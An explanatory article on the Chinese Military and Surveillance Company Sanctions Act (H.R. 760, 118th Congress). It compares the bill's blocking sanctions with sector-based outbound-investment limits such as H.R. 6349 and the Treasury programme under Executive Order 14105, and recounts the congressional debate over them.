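# The Chinese Military and Surveillance Company Sanctions Act (H.R. 760, 118th Congress)

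## What was the bill, and what would it have done?

The Chinese Military and Surveillance Company Sanctions Act (H.R. 760) was a bill before the US House of Representatives in 2023 and 2024 that never became law. Its sponsor was Andy Barr, a Republican from Kentucky. The bill would have frozen the American property of companies in China's defence and surveillance technology sectors and barred Americans from nearly all business with them. It was part of a wider congressional effort to keep American money and know-how from strengthening the Chinese armed forces. It competed with proposals, chiefly H.R. 6349, to restrict investment in whole fields of technology.

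Barr introduced the bill on 2 February 2023, and the House referred it to the Foreign Affairs and Financial Services committees. It had no cosponsors at first, but five Republicans and two Democrats joined between July and September 2023, according to Government Publishing Office records. Barr had already proposed sanctions in 2021 on companies that the Defense Department had listed as Chinese military companies, as Ripon Advance reported in *Barr offers bill to thwart real imminent national security threats from China*.

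H.R. 760 has two quite different versions, the one Barr introduced and a replacement he offered when the Financial Services Committee took up the bill in September 2023. Both drew on existing sanctions powers and government lists.

### The tools it built on

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. IEEPA allows the President to block property and prohibit transactions after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers the resulting sanctions.

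The heaviest of these measures is the blocking sanction. Suppose OFAC blocks a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras. The company still owns any money it keeps in a New York bank but cannot move it. If a customer in Brazil pays for cameras in dollars and the payment passes through an American bank, that bank must freeze it. American suppliers and lenders must stop doing business with the company unless OFAC grants a licence. OFAC names blocked persons on its Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List, and foreign banks and traders tend to avoid anyone on it to protect their own access to the dollar. The opening findings of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chinese Military and Surveillance Company Sanctions Act of 2023* (2023), the text Barr introduced, list this effect on third countries among the advantages of blocking.

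The measures in force against Chinese military companies were much lighter. In November 2020, President Trump issued Executive Order 13959, which barred Americans from dealing in the publicly traded securities of companies listed under a 1999 defence law. President Biden's Executive Order 14032, of June 2021, made the Treasury responsible for naming the companies and extended the ban to China's surveillance technology sector. They now appear on the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List, or NS-CMIC List. Americans may not buy a listed company's traded shares or bonds, but because this list is separate from the SDN list, it does not stop them from selling the company machinery or giving it a private loan.

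Two other lists matter to the bill. The Defense Department keeps the 1260H List, named after a section of the defence law for fiscal year 2021, which covers Chinese military companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. Being on this list does not automatically subject a company to the Treasury's securities ban. A House bill recorded in The Lobby News' *H.R. 7075* (2026) was still proposing that link in January 2026. The Commerce Department keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom specified American goods and technology cannot be exported without a licence. It does not freeze their money.

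A Chinese company could be on the NS-CMIC List, the 1260H List and the Entity List at once and still legally borrow from an American bank, as long as the loan was not a publicly traded security.

Barr's bill set out to close that gap. According to its findings, the 2020 order covered only public securities, leaving out all other equity and debt finance as well as the ordinary business with Americans that helps a company earn and grow. The findings also said that such a ban "may be irrelevant" to a company that issues no public securities. Blaine Luetkemeyer, a Missouri Republican and the bill's first cosponsor, gave Huawei as an example when the committee debated the bill. Export Compliance Daily's *House Committee Advances China Sanctions Bill Seen as ‘Most Severe’ Ever Considered* (2023) reported his argument that Huawei depends on selling goods and services, importing advanced technology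 and using the dollar system, not on investment. The U.S. Senate's *Chinese Military and Surveillance Company Sanctions Act of 2024* (2024), a later bill with nearly the same title, identified another gap, which was that the securities ban may miss parts of a listed company's corporate family.

### Two versions of the bill

The February 2023 text took its targets from lists that already existed or were about to appear. The President would have had 180 days after the Defense Department submitted its first updated 1260H List following enactment to block every person on that list and the companies under the Treasury's securities ban. He would first have had to determine that the sanctions met "appropriate evidentiary standards" and would help to resolve the national emergency over China's military-industrial complex. The Treasury could have added targets by naming more companies under Executive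 Order 14032, but the bill provided no separate way to sanction a company that neither department had identified.

Barr's replacement text, the House Financial Services Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 760* (2023), instead began with what a company does. It required the President, within 180 days of enactment, to block any foreign person whom the Treasury found to "knowingly engage in significant operations" in China's defence or surveillance technology sector. The Treasury had to consult the State Department and, where it saw fit, the Defense Department. "Knowingly" covered those who should have known as well as those who did. The substitute did not define "significant" or the limits of the two sectors, so the Treasury would have had to decide both.

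The substitute still used the lists, but to select companies and other parties for review. It required the Treasury, at least once a year, to apply the test to the companies named in the annex to Executive Order 14032 and report the results to Congress. The Treasury also had to assess, with the State, Commerce and Defense Departments, whether existing powers already justified sanctions on companies on the 1260H List and on parties located in China that appeared on the Entity List or on two smaller Commerce lists, one of military end users and one of persons denied export privileges. The substitute required a report to Congress explaining why blocking might not apply to those listed. Export Compliance Daily described the determinations as annual for all these lists, but the substitute set a yearly interval only for the companies in the annex.

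In applying its test, the Treasury "may, to the extent practicable" pay particular attention to companies working in any of eight fields. The list began with AI and machine learning, followed by high-performance computing and semiconductors, with later entries including quantum technology, robotics, biotechnology and advanced materials. *Targeting China's Defense Industries*, by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, read this as a direction to the Treasury, but the word "may" made it optional. The fields were not a separate ground for sanctions, so a Chinese AI laboratory with no significant defence or surveillance business would have fallen outside the test however advanced its models were.

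People often call H.R. 760 a list-based bill, which is a fair description of the February text but suits the September substitute much less well. Under the substitute, a company on none of the lists could be blocked, and a company on all of them could escape blocking if the Treasury judged its defence work insignificant. The company did not have to be Chinese, since "foreign person" meant anyone who was not a US person. FedFin's *Daily Briefing* (2023), a newsletter for financial firms, accordingly described the bill as reaching the third-party companies that supply Chinese defence and surveillance firms. Whether a supplier counted would again have depended on the "significant operations" test.

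Under both texts, Americans had no new duties towards a company until the government named it. Under a sector restriction such as H.R. 6349, by contrast, investors must work out for themselves whether an unnamed company falls under the rule.

The remaining terms also shifted between February and September.

| | Introduced text, February 2023 | Substitute, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days after the next 1260H List | 180 days after enactment |
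| Presidential waiver | No time limit; written certification that it serves the national interest | Up to one year for a given person, renewable; report to Congress with reasons |
| Exceptions | Intelligence activities; imports of goods | The same, plus law enforcement, official US government business, and sales of food, farm commodities, medicine and medical devices or humanitarian aid |
| Existing securities ban | President must revoke the parts that blocking makes redundant | No provision |
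| Sunset | Powers and sanctions both end after seven years, or 30 days after the President ends the emergency if that comes first | Powers end on the same dates |

Some of these changes appear to fix problems in the original bill. The February deadline depended on the Defense Department's list, so a late list would have delayed the sanctions. The substitute also dropped a riskier clause on the existing securities ban. That clause required the President to revoke, within 180 days of enactment, any prohibition in Executive Order 14032 that was "less restrictive than" the new sanctions. Any ban on buying shares is less restrictive than blocking, so the clause, read literally, could have freed a company from the securities ban even though the President had declined to block it.

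The sunset clause in the February text would have ended both the authority to impose sanctions and "any sanctions imposed" under it. The substitute's clause mentioned only the authority, so it is unclear whether a company blocked in the third year would have stayed blocked after the seventh.

Both versions used IEEPA's penalties. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney give the statutory amounts, before adjustment for inflation: a civil fine of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and for wilful violations a criminal fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both. These penalties would have applied to people who broke the ban by dealing with a blocked company, while the company's own punishment was being blocked.

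The September wording comes from the draft Barr brought to the committee, dated 15 September 2023. It may differ from the official version, which accompanies House Report 118-804, *Chinese Military and Surveillance Company Sanctions Act of 2023* (2024), which the House Financial Services Committee filed on 5 December 2024. The Government Publishing Office records the committee's action as "in the Nature of a Substitute (Amended)", which could mean that members altered the substitute or only that the substitute altered the original bill. FedFin's same-day report mentioned amendments to another bill but none to this one.

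A better check is the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 760, Chinese Military and Surveillance Company Sanctions Act of 2023* (2023), a cost estimate of the bill as the committee approved it. The office described the same test of knowing operation in the two sectors as the draft, the same kind of assessment of listed companies and the same annual report on the annex, so the core of the substitute very probably survived. It also referred to a list of "Military-Civil Fusion Contributors", which is probably another name for the Defense Department's list under section 1260H, the section cited in the draft. The office's summary left out the waiver, the exceptions and the sunset, so the draft is weaker evidence of what the committee finally adopted on those points.

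### Why it reached far beyond investment

Barr's bill, H.R. 760, would have stopped more than investment, although it came up while Congress was debating outbound investment, meaning investment by Americans in companies or projects abroad. The operative clause, the same in both texts, required the President to block "all transactions in property and interests in property" of the target wherever that property was in the United States, entered it, or came into the possession or control of a US person. This would have covered bank loans, software licences, consulting contracts and shipments of machine tools as well as venture capital stakes.

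The rule would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, anyone physically in the United States, and companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches. The substitute's definition did not cover subsidiaries incorporated abroad or foreign suppliers, such as German or Japanese firms. Those suppliers might well still have stopped dealing with a blocked company to protect their access to American banks.

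Both texts contained a large exception for imports. They gave the President no authority to sanction the importation of goods, and they defined "good" to include almost any physical article, excluding only technical data. An American retailer could therefore have argued that it was still allowed to import cameras from a blocked manufacturer. It is less clear how the retailer would have paid, because a payment to a blocked company is itself a transaction in that company's property, and neither text addressed such payments. If OFAC had allowed them, the exception would have preserved some of the earnings criticized in the findings.

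### How much "shall" required

Both versions of H.R. 760 would have required sanctions only after the executive branch made a finding, which it could decline to make. Descriptions of the bill tended to stress the duty to sanction. A staff memorandum from the House Financial Services Committee (2023) summarised it as requiring the President to impose sanctions on companies involved with China's defence or surveillance technology sectors. In November 2023 a letter from the House Financial Services Committee (2023) to the armed services committees went further than either version, saying the bill would impose full blocking sanctions on "any defense-sector entity in China".

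The February version required the President to decide whether blocking a company would help to resolve a national emergency, which is a policy judgement. A President who wanted calm relations with Beijing could simply have decided that it would not, and the bill required no report on companies left alone. The September substitute required the Treasury to decide what a company's business was, which is closer to a question of fact. Once the Treasury found significant defence operations, sanctions could be avoided only by a waiver, which had to be justified to Congress and renewed every year. The Treasury also had to account for the listed companies it passed over. So although the substitute gave up automatic use of the lists, it required a record when the government chose not to act.

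How much pressure that would have created is uncertain, because "significant" is vague and having to explain a decision would not have dictated what the Treasury decided. At the committee's session, Barr said he fully expected the Treasury to find that the NS-CMIC companies met the test, but acknowledged that it might not do so in the first year. In that case, Export Compliance Daily quoted him as saying, "a sword will be dangling over every CMIC company" until the next annual review, and many banks and suppliers would decide that the business was not worth the risk. On this view, the bill could have worked partly through fear of a listing, even if the listing never came. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, put more value on the bill's limits, saying that Democrats and Treasury officials had contributed to the text to make it "sufficiently narrow and executable".

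### What the Congressional Budget Office expected

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, published its estimate for H.R. 760 on 2 October 2023. It expected the required reports to cost less than $500,000 over five years and the bill to have an insignificant effect on federal revenue and direct spending.

The office also estimated the cost to private parties, since the bill would forbid Americans to make transactions that were then legal. It measured that cost as the income they would lose, and put it well below $198 million a year, the 2023 threshold in the federal law on unfunded mandates. The office reasoned that the administration could already block companies in these sectors, so the bill's only effect would come from any blocking it added. Based on data on similar sanctions, it expected the additional blocking to affect only a small number of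 people.

The first part is sound. H.R. 760 would have given the President little new power, though it would have added a deadline, a test and a duty to report. The second part is a forecast of how the Treasury would behave, and it is hard to reconcile with Barr's description of the bill as the "most severe set of financial restrictions" the House had ever considered. Export Compliance Daily named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among the companies that might face sanctions. Blocking firms of that size would have ended whatever licensed sales American suppliers still made to them, and the losses could have been large. The low estimate makes sense if the bill led the Treasury to block few additional companies, but Barr was counting on it to block many.

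## What were the alternatives to sanctioning named companies?

Four other approaches to controlling American investment in China were under discussion in 2023, and none depended on the government naming a company. Each required investors to find out what a Chinese business did and then, depending on the approach, submit the deal for review, report it or stay out of it. Three were bills, which the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) classifies as case-by-case review (H.R. 3136), notification (S. 2678) and prohibitions in key sectors (H.R. 6349). The fourth, President Biden's Executive Order 14105, was the only one to take effect.

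### What counted as an investment

The three bills defined a regulated deal, or "covered activity", in mostly the same way. Covered activities included buying a stake in a business from a "country of concern", lending to it on terms that carried governance rights, setting up a subsidiary in that country, and forming a joint venture or joint research project.

The shared wording also covered much more than investment in the usual sense. It included "operational cooperation, such as through supply or support arrangements", and new agreements to provide services such as marketing or maintenance. All three bills exempted ordinary business transactions but left regulators to define them, so an American company selling parts to a Chinese chipmaker could not have known from the text alone whether the sale was covered.

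### Review before the deal: H.R. 3136

Rosa DeLauro, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced H.R. 3136, the *National Critical Capabilities Defense Act of 2023*, in May 2023. It would have created a Committee on National Critical Capabilities, with voting members from 13 agencies, to review money leaving the country. Some called this approach a "reverse CFIUS", after the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews some foreign purchases of American businesses.

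An investor planning a covered deal would have had to notify the committee at least 90 days before starting. The committee would then have had 45 days to decide whether to open a review, and 90 days from the review's start to announce whether it would act. It could have left the deal alone, attached conditions, or prohibited it if conditions proved inadequate. To act, it would have needed credible evidence of a national security risk and would have had to conclude that laws other than IEEPA were not enough. The committee could also have reviewed unreported deals and banned whole categories of activity.

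A full review could have ended 135 days after the notice, about six weeks after the investor planned to start, and the bill did not expressly require the investor to wait. The committee could impose temporary conditions in the meantime, and the government could ask a court to order the investor to sell. Fines could reach the greater of $250,000 and twice the value of the deal.

H.R. 3136 had no express exemption for publicly traded shares. On its face, the bill covered buying stock "with the goal of generating income or gain," and its sectors included car manufacturing. Buying even a few shares in a Chinese carmaker would therefore have been covered unless the committee set a minimum value or wrote an exemption.

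### Notice without a veto: S. 2678 and section 1085

Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked for much less. On 25 July 2023 the Senate passed their amendment to its NDAA for fiscal year 2024, where it became section 1085. Clifford Chance's *Senate Passed Amendment to the 2024 NDAA to Increase Oversight of Outbound Investment* (2023), a law firm's note, pointed out that the amendment did not require a reverse CFIUS review. Two days after the vote the senators introduced S. 2678, the *Outbound Investment Transparency Act of 2023* (2023). Its main terms match those of the amendment as they had submitted it, which is printed in the Congressional Record (2023).

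Under S. 2678, investors would have had to notify the Treasury of a covered deal at least 14 days before completing it. For a "secured transaction", a term the bill did not define, the deadline was 14 days after completion. The Treasury would have checked that each notice was complete, looked for unreported deals and sent Congress a yearly list.

S. 2678 gave the Treasury no power to stop a deal. It only made it unlawful to fail to provide the required information, or to misstate or omit material facts. To stop a deal after seeing a notice, a President would have had to use another law, such as IEEPA. Cornyn said in *Cornyn, Casey Outbound Investment Amendment Passes Senate* (Office of Senator John Cornyn, 2023) that the aim was to "increase the visibility of these investments" and help the government gather information. The bill had no express exemption for publicly traded shares, though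 the Treasury could have excluded small deals or whole categories by regulation.

### The executive order and the Treasury programme

President Biden issued Executive Order 14105 on 9 August 2023, and the Treasury's rule under it took effect on 2 January 2025. The rule covers certain American investments in Chinese businesses working on specified semiconductor, quantum or AI technologies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the programme bans investments involving technologies that pose an acute security risk and requires Americans to notify the Treasury of investments involving lower-risk technologies.

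No official reviews the deal in advance, so the investor has to work out which tier applies. The rule's "knowledge standard" sets out what an investor must know about a deal before the duties arise. The rule covers stakes in companies, certain loans, new operations in China, joint ventures, and some investments in foreign funds that the American knows will probably invest there. It does not cover ordinary supply contracts. An American who runs a foreign fund also may not knowingly direct it into a deal that the rule would forbid an American to make.

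The rule exempts publicly traded securities. The Treasury has said it is concerned with investments likely to convey "both capital and intangible benefits", and someone who buys shares on an exchange seldom gives the company useful contacts or help with management. The rule also exempts limited partners (investors who put money into a fund without running it) if their stake is $2 million or less or they have certain contractual assurances. It also exempts some transfers between an American parent and its foreign subsidiaries. If an investor makes a prohibited deal, the Treasury can use IEEPA to void it or force a sale.

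### The order's approach in statute: H.R. 6349

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Gregory Meeks, its senior Democrat, introduced H.R. 6349 on 9 November 2023. The committee's statement *McCaul, Meeks Introduce Bill to Restrict Outbound Investment* (2023) presented the bill as building on Biden's order. Had it become law, a later President could not have ended the approach simply by revoking an order.

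H.R. 6349, the *Preventing Adversaries from Developing Critical Capabilities Act* (2023), kept the two tiers but not the order's list of technologies. The President would have had a year to publish two lists, one of technologies that posed a "particularly acute threat" and one of those that might pose a threat. The bill would have barred Americans from covered activities involving the first list. For the second, they would have had to notify the government within 14 days after completing a deal, too late to prevent it. That duty would have begun 90 days after the list appeared, but the President would have had 180 days to finish the regulations, so investors might have had to report deals before the detailed rules existed.

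The bill exempted publicly traded securities, index funds, mutual funds and exchange-traded funds, regardless of which lists a company was on. It also exempted passive limited partners below a threshold that the President would set. But it listed board seats as a separate covered activity, so an investor who bought listed shares and then negotiated a seat on the board might still have been covered by the rule.

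H.R. 6349 was broader than the later Treasury programme in two ways. It covered more fields and countries, and it kept the language on supply and support arrangements, which could have brought in some suppliers. The bill would have required American companies to take "all reasonable steps" to stop foreign businesses they controlled from making prohibited deals, whereas H.R. 760 did not cover subsidiaries incorporated abroad.

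The President could have chosen any agency to run the system, with $25 million authorised for each of the first two years. The system would have been enforced through civil penalties, IEEPA and lawsuits by the Attorney General. The President could also have exempted any activity in the national interest, as long as Congress received notice within 48 hours.

| | H.R. 3136 | S. 2678 | Treasury programme | H.R. 6349 |
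|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | Chip manufacturing and packaging, AI, quantum, large batteries, critical minerals, drug ingredients, cars | Advanced chips, AI, quantum, hypersonics, satellite communications, laser scanning systems | Chips, AI, quantum | Chips, AI, quantum, hypersonics, high-performance computing |
| Countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | China | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea |
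| Publicly traded shares | No express exemption | No express exemption | Exempt | Exempt |
| Run by | New committee of 13 agencies | Treasury | Treasury | Agency chosen by the President |

### Three Chinese firms under three sets of rules

Three imaginary firms show how the NS-CMIC securities ban, H.R. 760 in its September 2023 version and H.R. 6349 would have differed in practice.

A large chipmaker whose shares trade in Hong Kong is on the NS-CMIC List, the 1260H List and the Entity List. Under the securities ban, American investors may not buy or sell those shares, or derivatives and funds "designed to provide investment exposure" to them (OFAC, 2021). Existing shareholders had 365 days to sell. According to the law firm Willkie, they did not have to sell, but anyone who still held shares after that needs OFAC's permission to sell them. American investors may still lend to the chipmaker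 privately, and American suppliers may sell to it if they have any export licence the Entity List requires.

H.R. 760 would have changed nothing for the investor or the supplier until the Treasury found that the chipmaker met the "significant operations" test. Blocking would then have stopped both the loan and the share trading, and frozen any shares the investor still held. Even if the supplier already had an export licence, it would have had to stop selling to the chipmaker unless OFAC licensed the sale.

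The securities ban would still have prevented the investor from buying the chipmaker's shares. H.R. 6349 by itself would have allowed the purchase, but it left the President's other powers intact. If the chips were on the list of acute threats, the bill would have added a ban on private stakes, joint factories and loans with governance rights. If they were on the other list, the investor could have made the deal and reported it. The supplier would have had to wait for the regulations to learn whether its contract counted as operational cooperation or ordinary business.

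Suppose an AI start-up that has no publicly traded shares and is on no government list wants money from an American venture capital fund. The securities ban would not stop the fund from buying a private stake, even if the Treasury named the company. The ban also would not stop an American cloud provider from selling the company computing time.

Under H.R. 760, the fund and the cloud provider could have gone ahead as long as the Treasury had not blocked the start-up, which it could not have done for AI work alone. If the Treasury had later found that the start-up did significant surveillance work, the fund could not have sold its stake without a licence, and the cloud provider would have had to cut off service.

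H.R. 6349 would have required the fund to investigate the start-up's technology before signing. If the technology was on the acute-threat list, the fund could not have invested. If it was on the notice list, the fund could have invested but would have had to report the deal afterwards. If it was on neither list, the fund would have had no duty under the bill. The cloud provider would have faced the same uncertainty as the chipmaker's supplier. The Treasury programme now in force requires the fund to make a similar check but does not cover ordinary cloud contracts.

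Suppose the Treasury blocks a chipmaker, and its owners form another company in China to make the same chips. The securities ban would not apply to the new company unless the Treasury named it, even if the chipmaker owned all of it. OFAC's *Chinese Military Companies Sanctions* explains that the ban applies to a subsidiary only if the government has listed that subsidiary. An American could invest in the new company or supply it without breaching that ban.

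Blocking sanctions work differently because of OFAC's 50 percent rule. OFAC treats a company as blocked, even if it has not named it, when one or more blocked persons together own at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly. If the chipmaker owned 30 percent of the new company and another blocked firm owned 25 percent, neither the investor nor the supplier could have dealt with the new company. If the chipmaker owned 49 percent and no other blocked person had a stake, the new company would not have been blocked automatically, even under the chipmaker's control. Americans still could not have used it as a go-between to deal with the chipmaker, and OFAC could have named it later.

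The rule covers what a blocked person owns, but not other companies with the same owners. If the Treasury had blocked only the chipmaker, Americans could still have invested in and supplied a new company owned directly by the chipmaker's shareholders. If the Treasury had blocked the shareholders as well, OFAC would have added up their stakes in the new company to decide whether it was also blocked. H.R. 760 allowed the Treasury to block shareholders, since its definition of a foreign person included individuals, but each shareholder would have had to meet the test of significant operations. The Treasury could also have blocked the new company for its own defence work.

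More recent guidance makes the ownership figure less decisive. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) warns that blocked persons sometimes give up property only on paper while keeping their interest in it. Selling the chipmaker's machines to the new company at a token price just before the sanctions would match at least two of OFAC's red flags. The law firm Davis Polk argues that when red flags are present, Americans can no longer rely on the 50 percent threshold alone and must also consider who controls the company and who benefits.

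Under H.R. 6349, the owners' identity would have mattered little. Once the ban took effect, a new company in China making chips on the acute-threat list would have been closed to private American investment, while the treatment of its suppliers would again have depended on the regulations. The owners might have had a better chance of avoiding the ban by setting up and running the company in Singapore. H.R. 3136 and S. 2678 generally covered businesses abroad if Chinese companies owned more than half of them, but H.R. 6349 had no such clause and left it to the President to extend the definition.

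## Would sanctions on companies have worked better than limits on sectors?

Barr and McCaul agreed that Americans should stop helping to arm China, but they disagreed about what Chinese companies gained from American investors and whether Congress could count on the Treasury to use its powers. They and their allies debated these questions mainly in three committee sessions: the Financial Services Committee's September 2023 markup of H.R. 760 (a meeting to debate and amend the bill), the Foreign Affairs Committee's markup of H.R. 6349 on 29 November 2023, and a Foreign Affairs hearing on 17 January 2024.

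### Did China need American money?

Patrick McHenry, the Republican chairman of the Financial Services Committee, thought China already had plenty of the capital that investment limits would withhold. In a May 2023 letter to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen (House Financial Services Committee, 2023), he pointed out that China held $3 trillion in reserves and had run a current account surplus of $417.5 billion the year before. He wrote that US limits on financing for Russian companies in 2014 had so little effect that the Treasury had to sanction the companies again in 2022. He added that US venture capital deals in China had already fallen by 87 percent since 2018.

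McHenry's footnote for the 87 percent cites a May 2021 report, which cannot have covered the two years before he wrote, but later figures support him. *Big Strides in a Small Yard*, an August 2023 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, put US venture investment in China at $1.3 billion in 2022, a 10-year low. That was about 91 percent below Rhodium's 2018 peak of $14.4 billion. S&P Global (2024) counted 116 funding rounds with American venture investors in 2023, down from 216 in 2022, and their total value fell from $8.26 billion to $3.93 billion. Those totals include money from other countries' investors in the same rounds, which helps explain why they are so much higher than Rhodium's.

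S&P Global attributed the 2023 drop in investment partly to American restrictions and political tension. Some investors may have left because Washington was threatening to force them out, so the drop does not show that their investment was unimportant.

McHenry's other example was SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. After the Treasury put SMIC under the securities ban, he wrote, its gross profit rose by 65 percent and its research spending by 15 percent. Barr used SMIC in the same way at the September markup, where he complained of a "fixation on investment", according to Export Compliance Daily. The example shows that the securities ban failed to cripple a large company with other sources of money. It is a poor test of H.R. 6349, which targeted private stakes and did not cover publicly traded shares. It is also awkward for Barr's side, because American export controls on SMIC's access to technology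 had not stopped the company either. French Hill, an Arkansas Republican who favoured sanctions, noted in January that SMIC and Huawei had gone on to develop an advanced 5G chip. Blocking sanctions would have gone further by cutting off dollar payments and most remaining American business, but nobody in these exchanges estimated how much more they would have hurt SMIC.

Some of McCaul's allies conceded that China did not need American cash. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, said at the January hearing, recorded in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Examining the Flow of U.S. Money into China's Military Might* (2024), that if a start-up needing $20 million was a good investment, the Chinese had $20 million. He still praised H.R. 6349 because he thought Americans would keep supplying China with advice and contacts as long as they profited from it. Peter Harrell, a former Biden White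 House official, explained that export controls stop an American from shipping an advanced chipmaking tool to China, but not from investing in a Chinese start-up that is trying to build the tool and then helping it hire engineers and find customers.

Export controls do not cover the introduction to a customer in Harrell's example, because an introduction is not controlled technology. This leaves a gap in the answer that Barr, McHenry and five colleagues gave in a House Financial Services Committee (2023) letter of 29 November 2023, which was that export controls already prohibit the transfer of know-how.

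Thomas Feddo, a former Treasury official who had worked at OFAC and later run the reviews of foreign investment in American companies, made a better case for sanctions. In *Statement of the Honorable Thomas P. Feddo* (2024), he pointed out that sanctions can stop consultants and advisers from selling a company the same help that an investor gives it. American Compass, a conservative think tank that supported sector restrictions, claimed that sanctions do nothing about mentoring or recruitment. That is wrong for a blocked company, which can receive almost no American services. The think tank had a stronger argument about timing. Americans had invested in SenseTime, a Chinese facial recognition company, as early as 2017, but Harrell said the US government did not understand the company's role in surveillance in Xinjiang until 2019.

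At least one American investor took part in 17 percent of the investment deals in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, seems to have had this figure in mind when he told the January hearing that the American share was "almost 20 percent." Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of all the money that went into the companies, but the American part of that sum is unknown. Chinese investors acting alone made 92 percent of the deals in which no American took part. *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, later counted 243 American investors in 760 deals between 2015 and 2023. It gave almost the same dollar total for nearly twice as many deals, so the total should not be read as the amount Americans paid.

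Nobody had measured the value of the know-how. Feddo called the data thin, and Harrell knew of no public total for investments that had harmed national security, though he said the administration had compiled a long confidential analysis. McHenry had asked Yellen to name up to ten Chinese technologies that existed because of American investment. Matthew Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser under President Trump, instead named a company, 4Paradigm. The AI firm, which had early money from Goldman Sachs and Sequoia Capital, had reportedly sold the Chinese military decision-making software for battalion commanders. This example shows where the money went, but 4Paradigm might have found other backers.

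McCaul and six other Republicans have since claimed a success for investment limits. In a February letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), they wrote that Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, left China after losing access to American capital and technology, and that Meta then bought it. Because Manus lost both, the case is weak evidence about the effect of investment limits alone.

Barr and McHenry therefore had the stronger argument about cash. Barr also got Pottinger to agree that a ban on American investment would not necessarily affect Beijing's subsidies to a company, and would not affect the company's sales abroad or, unless allies joined in, the money it raised from other foreigners. Blocking sanctions could restrict at least the sales and the money from other foreigners, but only after the Treasury had named the company.

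### Could companies escape?

McCaul's usual objection was that sanctioned companies "simply change the names", as he put it in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Markup of Various Measures* (2024). Barr replied that OFAC was agile enough to keep up. Barr was right about renaming, because a blocked company remains blocked under a new name, but new companies with different owners are harder to catch. Harrell said that after the Trump administration restricted exports to Huawei, front companies obtained the technology on its behalf, and that the Biden administration responded in October 2022 with controls on advanced chip technology going to all of China. But Huawei was evading export controls, so its success does not show how it would have fared under blocking sanctions.

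The existing securities ban was also weak partly because Washington had chosen to narrow it. According to Pottinger, President Trump's version covered subsidiaries, which raised the number of companies covered from some 40 to about 1,100. President Biden's version dropped the subsidiaries. Blocking sanctions, under their 50 percent rule, would have automatically covered the majority-owned ones again.

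Barr had a weaker answer on start-ups. Brad Schneider, an Illinois Democrat, asked whether company sanctions would catch an AI firm that was just beginning to develop its technology. Pottinger said they "could easily miss that", and Harrell said the Treasury could not know all the millions of companies in China. A sector rule would cover the investment even if no one in government had heard of the firm, and if the deal required only a notice, the government would learn from it that the firm existed. H.R. 760 let the Treasury block unlisted companies, but by the time officials had found the start-up and established what it did, the American investor might already have provided most of the help.

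The drawback of a sector rule is that investors have to work out for themselves which companies it covers. Pottinger told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Beijing was shutting down the research firms that foreigners use to trace who owns what in China. He meant this as an argument against company sanctions, but it applies equally to an American fund trying to find out what a start-up does. Feddo raised the problem when he criticized the Treasury's August 2023 proposal for its own sector rules. The proposal would have covered some AI systems only if their use was "primarily" or "exclusively" for purposes such as military work or mass surveillance, which an investor would struggle to establish from outside.

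Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, compared sector rules to the American law on conflict minerals, which had once required him to certify the origins of metal that his small business could not trace. Harrell thought the comparison unfair, since anyone who invests in a Chinese AI company presumably knows that it is an AI company. That is true, but the rules would have depended on what kind of AI the company made.

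Limits on sectors were difficult to define. Feddo noted that the Treasury had asked the public 83 questions about its proposal and received more than 60 substantive comments, and that its suggested definition of AI was broad enough to cover almost any system that generates outputs. Harrell, who had worked on the executive order, admitted that the definitions were among its most complicated parts. He said the government was concerned about military and surveillance uses and the most capable general models, not a Chinese hotel's chatbot. Hill still expected an "army of lawyers", and thought it better to name a company such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, than to cut off investment in AI.

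Definitions also go out of date. Feddo told a Financial Services subcommittee that the technologies change too fast for rules like those in H.R. 6349, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a group representing American producers. A threshold that singles out the most powerful AI models one year may cover ordinary ones a few years later, and so restrict investments that no longer matter. Harrell answered that export controls had faced the same problem with semiconductors for years, and that businesses had learned to live with the controls. Company lists also need updating, or they miss new companies.

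### Would the Treasury have acted?

Barr's plan would work only if the Treasury either blocked the companies on the NS-CMIC List, as he expected, or kept their banks and suppliers afraid that it would.

McCaul doubted this because of Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance equipment that he accused of contributing to the repression of the Uyghurs. Hikvision was already under the securities ban. McCaul and Meeks had asked the Treasury to decide whether to sanction it further, and the Treasury had declined. McCaul said "the weakness of the sanction model" was that the Treasury would not impose sanctions. At the same hearing, he first said that the Treasury had decided against sanctions and later that it had said they could not be done. The remedy would depend on whether the Treasury was unwilling to impose sanctions or believed it lacked the legal grounds.

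Barr called the Treasury's reply to McCaul troubling and cited it as an argument for his own bill, H.R. 760, which would have required the department to explain to Congress every year why it was not blocking Hikvision, rather than letting it send one perfunctory letter. Pottinger preferred sector restrictions but said he would welcome an annual requirement. The Heritage Foundation's *House Republicans Should Be Supporting, Not Blocking, Investment Curbs on China* (2023) was more pessimistic. It said the Treasury had long refused to impose such sanctions even when the law required them, but gave no example.

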